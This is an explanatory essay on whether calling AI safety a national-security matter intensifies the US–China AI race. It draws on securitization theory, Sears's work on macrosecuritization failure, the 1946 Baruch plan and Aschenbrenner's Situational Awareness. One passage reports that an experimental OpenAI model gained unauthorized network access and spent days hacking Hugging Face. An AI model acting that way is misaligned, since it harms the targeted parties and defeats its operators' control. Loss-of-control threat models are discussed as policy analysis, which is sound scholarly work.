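# Does framing AI safety as national security intensify the US–China race?

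## What national-security framing is, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can reason through long problems, write software and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Laboratories in the United States and China build most of them, and the public can use them cheaply. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, the lead essay in a collection from the Brookings Institution think tank, notes that several hundred dollars buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Math Olympiad.

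AI safety is the effort to keep such models from causing serious harm. People might use a model to break into a bank's computers or make a pathogen. A model might also cause harm itself by pursuing its assigned goal in ways its makers never intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Much of the practical work is testing models before release. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, describes red-teaming, in which a team plays the part of a hostile user; human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task such as building a bomb when a model helps them; and automated benchmarks. AI companies had promised to run such tests, but Wilson pointed out that nothing stopped a company from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be unsafe.

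National-security framing presents AI safety as a matter of protecting the state, so that security institutions (defence ministries, intelligence agencies, export-control offices) take charge of it for security reasons. People who want stronger AI safety measures have to persuade governments, and this framing is one way to do so. English speakers use "safety" for preventing harm in general, including harm from unintended faults, while "security" usually implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observes. A cracked aircraft wing is a safety problem, for example, while a hijacker is a security problem. Moving AI safety under national security therefore either introduces an adversary or treats something without hostile intent as one.

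### Three threats, two framings

A politician who calls AI a national-security matter may mean a threat from another state, from people outside government who misuse the technology, or from the AI system itself. The policies that follow differ a good deal with the threat.

A national-security framing is a rival framing when the threat is another state, here usually China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a blunt version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win" (quoted in Deogin's 2024 critique, *Against Aschenbrenner*). Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

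Safety advocates often use the race with China to argue for safety. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* makes this argument in its title. AE Studio's *Media & writing* page summarizes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article with the line "Winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem." But opponents of regulation appeal to the same fear of losing. A Senate Commerce Committee document states that "the United States must beat China in the AI race" and gives this as a reason to reject European-style rules. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that lighter regulation is among the most popular causes Republicans link to the race. Some politicians want both to beat China and to have safeguards. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, quoted at length in Yaffee's *America must win the AI race,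 but safety can't be an afterthought* (2026), takes this position but leaves open whether industry or Congress should supply the safeguards.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presents the most developed rival framing from a company that also campaigns for safety. Anthropic asks Washington to tighten export controls on advanced chips to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over Chinese laboratories. Most of its reasons concern repression and military power, but one directly concerns safety. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese laboratories are closely matched, firms will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

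The other two threats endanger both countries, and a framing built on either is a shared-danger framing. For example, Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side of an unofficial US–China dialogue, writes in the Brookings collection that preventing attacks by non-state actors is, for both governments, "a matter of shared national security, societal stability, and global public interest". Chan's companion essay describes such attacks, including AI-assisted intrusions into a utility company and biological weapons in the hands of people with no training.

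AI systems could themselves threaten security through loss of control, which means acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, which many experts think is at risk from "superintelligent AI systems that escape our control". This risk sounded remote to many people in 2025, but it sounds less so after July 2026, when, in Yaffee's account, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks and spent days hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, an international relations scholar, in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), cited reports of AI "going rogue" and judged an unregulated AI industry a greater security threat to the United States than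 a surge in Chinese capabilities. This argument also appeals to national security, but its conclusion conflicts with the president's.

### What it would mean for the race to intensify

In this dispute, a race is a competition in which each side speeds up, or cuts safety margins, because it expects the other to do so. This definition doesn't require a finish line, so it can apply to AI even though both Anthropic and an article in Lawfare deny that AI has one. "Intensify" is vaguer and can refer to at least five things that an outsider could observe.

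| Meaning of "intensify" | What an observer could look at |
|---|---|
| Faster development | Time between major models; growth in their measured abilities |
| More spending | Defence budget requests; investment in chips and data centres |
| Thinner safety margins | Length and depth of testing before release; publication of results; repeal or delay of rules |
| More hostile beliefs | What officials say, in public and private, about the other side's aims |
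| Fewer agreements | Official talks, alert channels and joint commitments |

Some figures already exist for spending and safety margins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that defence contractors lobbied for the increase by pointing to China. Anthropic cites a count in which only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The evidence for hostile beliefs is mostly rhetoric. For example, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that American officials cast their own country as the "superhero" of the contest.

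None of these numbers is enough by itself to show that framing was the cause. AI improved sharply between 2021 and 2024, which would have given any defence ministry reason to ask for more. Commercial rivalry between firms in the same country can also reduce safety margins.

The five can also move apart. Money and testing are an easy case. Wilson estimated that a good set of tests would cost about $235,000, against $191 million to train Google's Gemini model, or 0.12 per cent. A government could pay for a vast build-up and insist on every test. (Her figures price the tests and leave out the weeks of delay, which a company in a hurry may mind more.)

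A faster race also may not mean a higher risk of war, though experts disagree about this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when each state can misjudge what the other has. AGI is roughly a system that performs valuable tasks of all kinds at least as well as people do. If Kreps is right, a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety and security. The editors did not require contributors to use a common definition of a race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*,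 Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China, including one to build AI into national-security organizations and one "to the bottom".

In chip policy, confrontation with China and caution about AI can combine in unexpected ways. Anthropic's plan is confrontational because it would cut China off from the best hardware, but it is also meant to allow more time for testing. The Trump administration has at times been less confrontational and less cautious. David Sacks, formerly its chief AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers at home. Which approach makes the race more intense depends on which row of the table is used to judge it.

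Hostility and agreements can increase at the same time. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in a November 2026 speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of both unresolved differences with China and a new US–China dialogue on AI with a direct channel for serious incidents.

### The worry, in four premises

The critics' case against national-security framing has several parts, which different people hold in different combinations. Set out in order, it runs:

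1. The way influential people frame AI changes what governments believe and do.
2. The rival framing entrenches zero-sum thinking, in which one side's gain is the other's equal loss.
3. The rival framing justifies secrecy and exceptional rules.
4. The rival framing forecloses cooperation on dangers that both countries share.

The other three premises depend on premise 1. If Washington and Beijing would have behaved the same way however AI was described, then the rival framing is a symptom of their rivalry and changing it would achieve little. Deogin asserts the premise in its boldest form, claiming that Aschenbrenner's account of a struggle with China makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Brundage and Werner hold a more specific version, about signals. They argue that if Beijing concludes that American leadership in AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, it may take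 extreme steps, from cutting corners on safety to war.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht also worried that talk could bring about what it predicts, but doubted that Washington had yet accepted the national-security framing. Leicht noted that when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. By September 2026, however, Trump was posting "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and naming China as the main threat to an American victory.

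Premise 2 has supporters in both countries. Deogin expects the rival framing to put supremacy ahead of safety. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, in Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, criticizes a winner-takes-all approach that pushes safety and long-term risk aside. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that message, so Xin's remarks are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to print than of how Americans think. A concession from the Center for AI Policy is more telling, because the Center uses the rival framing itself. Its *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* calls zero-sum competition "a dangerous framework", but sets that concern aside as outside its scope and argues that safety rules will not make America lose the race.

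For premise 3, the critics draw on securitization theory, which studies how an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Those measures can add restrictions or remove them. Deogin fears a loss of open questioning and debate. Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fears that ordinary rules will be removed, because once AI leadership counts as national security, a policy choice with several reasonable answers becomes a yes-or-no question of national survival, and regulation is rejected. Premise 3 depends less on having a foreign rival than the other three premises do, because a government that feared only terrorists with AI-designed pathogens would also find reasons for secrecy.

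Premise 4 matters most to those who think loss of control is the main danger, because one country's precautions give little protection against another country's accident. The Transformer article, whose author wrote a longer study with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the story of a race is already undermining cooperation. It reports that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant comment on the AI Action Plan at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, just as the plan came out. The participant said its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes a way American rhetoric could weaken Chinese caution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Singer 2025) reports that some people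 regard cooperation on AI as an unacceptable national-security risk in itself, which is the attitude the critics have in mind.

### The two replies

One reply is that only national-security institutions have the power to make AI developers take safety measures and to protect the most dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner is the person most often associated with this argument. By Deogin's account, his greatest fear is that China or another adversary will steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system able to automate AI research. Start-ups are not good at stopping foreign intelligence services. Deogin concedes part of the point, saying that a state-run effort of the kind Aschenbrenner calls "the Project" probably could not happen unless governments treated AI as an emergency, whereas companies could adopt their own safety policies without that. The argument depends largely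 on the claim that no other institutions could do the job. Wilson starts from the same problem, that companies can ignore their voluntary promises, but proposes to solve it with an act of Congress.

The other reply is that security reasoning has produced restraint before. Brundage and Werner point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements, supported a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons and set up crisis hotlines during the decades they competed for nuclear advantage. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) adds that the two countries cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. This reply is compatible with premise 1, and Brundage and Werner accept both. They think American framing can frighten Beijing into recklessness, but also that two hostile states can agree on safety when each sees its own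 survival at stake.

Anthropic and Bessent make an argument similar to the historical reply, but based on bargaining strength. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best while the United States has a large lead. Bessent said in May 2026 that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because America was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. On this view, competing hard leads China to negotiate, so premise 4 is backwards.

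## Securitization theory: how an issue becomes a security matter

The critics' claim that the rival framing justifies secrecy and exceptional rules rests on a theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call them and their colleagues the Copenhagen School. The Copenhagen School asked how people come to treat something as a matter of security and what changes once they do, while most security experts asked how dangerous a threat was.

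In their account, a government may leave an issue alone or handle it through ordinary politics, in which people argue publicly and weigh one good against another. Securitization moves the issue out of ordinary politics. In the book's words, it "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025).

### The five steps

1. Someone with standing speaks, usually on behalf of a state or another powerful institution.
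2. The speaker names a referent object, which is the thing in need of protection, such as the nation.
3. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of the referent object.
4. The speaker calls for extraordinary measures, which normal politics would not allow.
5. An audience accepts the claim or refuses it.

The first four steps make up what the theorists call a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized only if the audience accepts.

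Survival matters because it outranks everything else. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver described a security problem as one that could "alter the premises for all other questions". If a state is about to lose its independence, for example, its school budget hardly matters. A speaker who persuades people that survival is at stake therefore doesn't have to argue about costs. Abiri describes this effect when complaining that AI policy has become a yes-or-no question of national survival.

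The theorists treat calling something a security issue as a speech act, in which the speaker does something by saying the words. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparisons with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Just as a promise creates an obligation, a successful claim about security creates a right to use emergency powers.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* takes the first four steps. His past work at OpenAI gave him standing with some readers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) interprets his referent object as the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the main threat. His extraordinary measure is the state-run Project. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme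 to speed up work on AGI. The commission had far more standing than Aschenbrenner, but its recommendation was still only a securitizing move, which Congress would have accepted by funding the programme.

The size of a danger doesn't decide whether people treat it as a security matter. Suppose smoke from a coal-fired power plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Few people would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile fired across the same border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. Someone chose to fire the missile and may fire another, so the difference isn't arbitrary, but the number of deaths can't explain it. An AI accident that shut down a hospital network would resemble the power plant, while a foreign army's cyberattack on it would resemble the missile, even if both killed the same number of patients.

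### Why the authors preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization moves an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics. Hansen (2012) notes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called it the preferred "long-range option".

The preference came from Wæver's work on Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could label almost any contact with the West a security threat and then claim the right to suppress it. Wæver concluded that conditions there would improve only as fewer things counted as security, and he summarized this as "less security, more politics!"

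He also worried more generally about abuse, because people in power who declare a security problem gain a special right to act and also decide when that right applies. Hansen adds a reason why the step is hard to undo. Governments can withhold information about security matters, so the public may never learn the facts that would have made it want to return to ordinary politics.

Wæver's discussion of the environment is the closest precedent for the argument about AI safety. By the end of the 1980s, campaigners and some officials were calling environmental damage a security threat, because the word "security" attracts money and urgency. Safety advocates use it for the same reason today. Wæver thought the campaigners were making a mistake, and he gathered several objections:

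- People rarely damage the environment on purpose, whereas security policy developed to deal with opponents who intend harm.
- Security problems call up centralized state responses, which Richard Moss thought unsuitable for most environmental problems.
- Talk of security encourages thinking in terms of "us" and "them", which draws attention away from a country's own contribution to the damage.

Much of this applies to loss of control over AI. It requires no hostile intent, and an American laboratory could cause it as easily as a Chinese one, so a public that has learned to watch China may pay too little attention to American laboratories. Moss's point applies less well. A central authority would have an easier job with AI than with pollution, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while almost everyone pollutes.

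The preference for desecuritization also had exceptions. Wæver later wrote, in a passage Hansen quotes, that some scenarios are worrying enough that a responsible person would securitize "in order to block the worst". Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone could reasonably claim that exception, so the general preference doesn't settle whether to securitize AI.

Nor can a politician desecuritize an issue by announcement. To declare that Chinese AI is no longer a threat is still to discuss it as a possible threat. Hansen finds that desecuritization has taken four forms:

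- The parties start to handle an issue in other terms while the larger conflict continues in the background, as in the détente between the Cold War blocs.
- A new threat replaces the old one.
- A political settlement removes the original grievance.
- The issue drops out of public view, which can silence the people at risk.

If Washington stopped talking about China and began talking about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, it would replace the rival framing with a shared-danger framing, but AI would still be a security matter.

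### Threats, risks and normal politics

People sometimes talk about security without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Writing about climate change in 2012, Olaf Corry argued that such talk has its own logic, which he called "riskification". Mark Rhinard and colleagues later distinguished threat-based talk, risk-based talk and normal politics. The table follows Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's version of this distinction.

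| | How speakers present the problem | What they call for | What they can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based security talk | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Defence against an outside threat | Secrecy and unconstrained action |
| Risk-based security talk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better management and more resilience | Precautions, including safety margins |
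| Normal politics | A manageable issue | The greatest benefit overall | Trade-offs with other goods |

The rival framing is usually threat-based, because it involves an enemy. A shared-danger framing can be threat-based or risk-based. Officials who fear an AI-designed pathogen might set up a secret programme to hunt the people who could make one, or they might require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state and may be humanity as a whole, can also take either form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based, but statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk-based.

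They prefer risk-based talk to threat-based talk because they expect it to combine more easily with international agreements. They concede, however, that people who constantly hear about risks may come to feel permanently insecure and start to monitor their own behaviour.

### Measuring the language in American documents

To find out which kind of talk Americans use about AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation", "militarization" and "adversary", taking some from the theory and adding others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

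Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created to advise the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The figures are shares of all the codings in each document.

| Code | National Security Commission on AI (2019) | Biden's executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
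| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. The most common code in the executive order was "risk", at 42.24 per cent. Across all 25 texts, the codes "regulation" and "risk" appeared in the same passage 66 times, "regulation" and "adversary" only once, and "militarization" and "adversary" 18 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate shapes its language, which is plausible, since Congress would expect a national security commission to write about national security. They also noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from President Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They called this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on military uses of AI focused mainly on managing risk.

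The study uses a small corpus that the researchers chose themselves, so its percentages don't describe American debate as a whole. The corpus ends in 2024, before Trump's second term and the AI incidents of 2026. The codes reflect a document's subject as well as its framing. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the codings in a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing on AI and national security, about four times its share in the commission's report. The service writes neutral explanations for members of Congress, but even a neutral explanation of military AI will mention the military throughout.

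The study's most important limitation for the question of a race is that it measures only language. Its counts cannot show whether the commission's language changed a budget, a law or a decision in Beijing. Its conclusion that threat-based talk makes cooperation harder comes from theory and earlier literature.

### Three objections

The most obvious objection to securitization theory is that the threat may be real. China might use advanced AI to coerce its neighbours, and a theory about speeches can seem beside the point. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the usual reply that calling an issue securitized means that someone persuaded an audience, which leaves open whether the danger exists. Wæver likewise accepted that environmental damage could be serious while doubting that it was useful to call it "security". The reply is sound, but it means the theory can't show that an emergency response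 is unjustified, so critics of the rival framing need separate evidence about China. Wæver refused to base the choice of whether to securitize an issue on any objective measure of the threat. Rita Floyd, by contrast, has developed a theory that separates morally right securitizations from wrong ones.

Other critics argue that routine practice can make something a security matter before anyone gives a speech. Christina Boswell, who studied migration control in Europe, suggested that agencies may adopt security practices without a signal from politicians. Roxanne Lynn Doty found civilian patrols doing security work on the US–Mexican border long before officials spoke of a threat. An AI equivalent would be an export-control office that quietly added items to its list each year. Hansen replies that such routines often rest on earlier acceptance that nobody needs to repeat. If no one ever approved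 a practice, critics can expose it, and politicians must then defend it or stop it. Her reply is reasonable for old institutions, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because silence can count as evidence of an earlier speech.

The third objection concerns the audience. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* criticizes the Copenhagen School for assuming a receptive audience that simply grants or refuses acceptance. Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions and vagueness in the theory's central concepts. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites a warning by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka that researchers can't properly compare explanations until they specify what counts as an audience.

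Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. They treat this as a sign that fear of catastrophic AI is influencing policy. It shows that a powerful listener took the warning seriously, but not that she accepted emergency powers. A partial way to judge acceptance is to identify whose consent a proposed measure needs. An American Manhattan Project for AI would need money from Congress, so votes on its budget would be better evidence of acceptance than speeches or opinion polls.

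### What the theory can and cannot predict about AI

Securitization theory suggests that if Americans accept that Chinese AI threatens the nation's survival, they will tolerate more secrecy, leave more decisions to central state bodies and pay less attention to dangers that begin at home. The coding study also suggests that if responsibility for AI moves from civilian departments to defence agencies, official language will focus more on threats.

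Not every AI safety measure needs securitization. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that aviation and pharmaceutical companies meet similar requirements under normal politics. They think the government would probably need securitization before it could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability. Advocates who want only reporting and testing may therefore be taking on the risks of emergency language without needing it.

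Wæver also gives a reason to expect a race to intensify, which he took from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Clausewitz held that starting a war is a political decision, but once it has begun, each side is under pressure to commit everything it has. Wæver argued that challenge, resistance and escalation could follow one another in the same way outside the military field, though he allowed that other forces hold escalation back in practice. He argues by analogy and does not estimate how much faster or more dangerous a race would become.

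Predicting whether a particular move will succeed is harder. Wæver admitted that the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 had surprised him too. He describes it as a failed speech act, because the rulers' appeals to security stopped working even among their own elites.

For studying a race, the theory's greatest gap is that it doesn't explain how rivals react to each other. Its five steps describe a speaker and an audience, and in most applications both belong to the same country. Jinghan Zeng has used the same theory to study speakers and audiences in China. But without an account of how rivals react, the theory can't predict what either government will do when it sees the other securitize AI.

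## Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people in every country, so protection against either may require agreement between governments that see each other as enemies. Securitization theory at first dealt poorly with such cases because its speaker and audience usually belonged to one country. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, tried to extend the theory to them. They had previously argued that most securitization happens between states and groups of similar size, which can easily cast each other as threats. Someone who speaks for humanity has more trouble finding an audience because no parliament or electorate represents everyone.

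Their new term, macrosecuritization, means securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a macrosecuritization organizes many smaller security disputes around one central danger. During the Cold War, for example, the United States claimed to defend the free world and the Soviet Union claimed to defend socialism, and both treated civil wars in Asia and Africa as parts of a single contest.

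A security framing that aims to protect something larger than a nation, known as macrosecuritization, isn't more peaceful just because it is broader. The free world is bigger than the United States, but defending it meant arming against the Soviet Union. For AI safety, the important kind of macrosecuritization aims to protect humanity, because the danger can then be the technology itself, which rivals could face together.

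### Sears's argument about great powers

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why governments do so little about dangers that could end civilization. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a security policy that would protect humankind through mutual restraint and resilience. He developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (usually cited as 2023), which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He died the following March, before he could turn it into a book.

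Sears reasoned that the great powers have to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf together, because there is no world government to do it. In another paper, he counted only the United States, Russia and China as great powers, because only they could endanger humanity by themselves. He argued that within each great power, the idea of protecting humanity through restraint by everyone competes with the idea of protecting the nation through military strength and a favourable balance of power. When the national idea wins, the powers put their own survival first, and the effort to protect humanity fails.

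Under his definition, someone with a reasonable claim to authority must first present an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and propose extraordinary action that offers hope. The attempt fails if states respond, but not in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

The thesis abstract, reprinted in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three factors that determine which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the strength of the domestic groups that speak for each account, and leaders' beliefs about threats. Macrosecuritization fails when these factors favour the national account, so that "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

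Sears examined ten attempts to treat an issue as a threat to humanity. In four, the great powers agreed on at least part of what the campaigners wanted.

| At least partial success | Failure |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| The ozone hole | Global warming |
| Nuclear winter (global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) | The climate emergency |
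| | Loss of biodiversity |
| | Artificial intelligence |

He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Some of the sorting is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asked in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether biological weapons should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty. Belfield also thought the superpowers' limits on anti-ballistic missiles were an excellent example of the consensus Sears was looking for.

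### The plan to control atomic energy

The attempt to control atomic energy is the closest case to AI because it also concerned a new technology with civilian and military uses. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations address the problem. The Soviet Union agreed in December to co-sponsor a UN commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

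The US government then had to decide what to propose. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that relied on a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the panel's most influential scientist. The panel saw a flaw in the obvious solution of banning bombs and sending inspectors. A country that enriches uranium or makes plutonium for peaceful purposes has already done much of the work for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its government intended.

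The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants itself. National governments would keep only safer activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. This would have made inspection much easier, because any country found enriching uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no great advantage over the others.

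President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had only after the system of control was working. Acheson's group had also expected a transition in stages, but it had avoided the subject of punishment. Acheson thought the new clause added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were, and he expected it to make the Soviets less willing to agree.

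Baruch addressed the commission on 14 June 1946 and began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the line as an epigraph. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

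The two sides never resolved this disagreement. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, during the talks. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The commission gave up in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb a month later.

### Why the plan failed

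Sears's explanation fits these events. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk and seemed to fear its rival more than the bomb. Baruch's opening line was about humanity, but his terms left the United States as the only country with atomic weapons during the transition.

It is hard to put much of the blame on Baruch, because even a more generous American offer would have reached Stalin after he had decided to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had begun work on one during the war, with help from spies inside the American project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin put a special committee led by his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash effort.

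*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that builds on Sears, supports this reading. Its author's summary for general readers, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says Truman was "only half persuaded" of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

Stalin was also reasoning about national security, which supports Sears's general claim that great powers put national survival first. But his reasoning doesn't show that the way people talked about the bomb made the difference. A scholar who thought states always pursue power, whatever language they use, would also have expected Stalin to want a weapon his main rival already had.

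Even if both leaders had sincerely believed the bomb threatened all of humanity, Truman would still have worried that the Soviets might hide a plant in Siberia, and Stalin that the Americans might secretly keep a few bombs. Whoever gave something up first would have been exposed if the other side cheated. Inspection was also a particular problem for Stalin, whose government hid a great deal from foreigners and its own people. A shared fear of the bomb would have given both men a reason to solve these problems, but they would still have had to find a way to do so.

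The 2026 article offers another explanation, based on timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, which could destroy cities but not civilization. By the time almost everyone recognized the danger, both superpowers had built their defences around nuclear weapons, and giving them up would have required great sacrifices. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

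The summary also suggests why governments have kept the weapons since. Many people believe nuclear weapons make major war less frequent, and deterrence may be fairly unlikely to fail in any one year. Each generation can therefore decide that keeping them is a good bet, while leaving most of the risk to its descendants. AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brought large profits and only a small additional chance of disaster.

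National-security reasoning on both sides clearly helped defeat the plan. The stronger claim, that different American rhetoric would have saved it, has much less support. Better rhetoric could have helped only if someone with power in Moscow was open to persuasion.

Nuclear arms control continued after Baruch's plan. Global Governance Forum's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes how governments negotiated partial measures "slowly but surely", including test bans and bans on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in orbit and on the seabed.

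### *Situational Awareness* and its critic

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known attempt to make superintelligence a matter of American national security. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He thinks the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to overcome even an enemy's nuclear deterrent, so he insists that the United States get there first.

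Aschenbrenner also argues that a longer lead would make AI development safer. If the United States is only a month or two ahead of China, it will have no time for caution. With a lead of a year or two, it could spend an extra six months of the intelligence explosion making sure its systems do what people want. He believes researchers can solve this problem, and that the lead would give them time to do so.

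Deogin's critique applies Sears's thesis to Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner sums up his position, which he calls "AGI realism", in three principles: superintelligence is a national-security issue, America must lead, and "we must not screw it up". Deogin points out that only the last concerns protecting humanity. By Deogin's count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" only 6. "Existential" appears 7 times, but only one use refers unambiguously to the risk AI poses to humanity, while three concern an "existential race" with China.

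The word counts reflect the essay's emphasis but exaggerate it. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people, which he can discuss at length without using the word "humanity". His dispute with Deogin is partly about whether a national lead is a good way to protect everyone.

Deogin thinks a government that saw AI supremacy as necessary for survival would be unlikely to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and American officials later worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A government can believe it is in a close race when it is far ahead, so Aschenbrenner's extra six months might never come.

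Another objection starts from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming might attack before the system was ready. Deogin expects this danger to make an agreement more attractive to both sides, and also thinks AI offers a better chance of agreement than the bomb did. In 1946 the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviets wouldn't promise to go without one until the Americans had given theirs up. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender it.

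The comparison is only partly encouraging. A country that expects to win the race still has to give up that expectation, and Deogin accepts that each side would have to monitor the other closely enough to detect a secret project. Baruch and Gromyko failed to solve this sort of monitoring problem.

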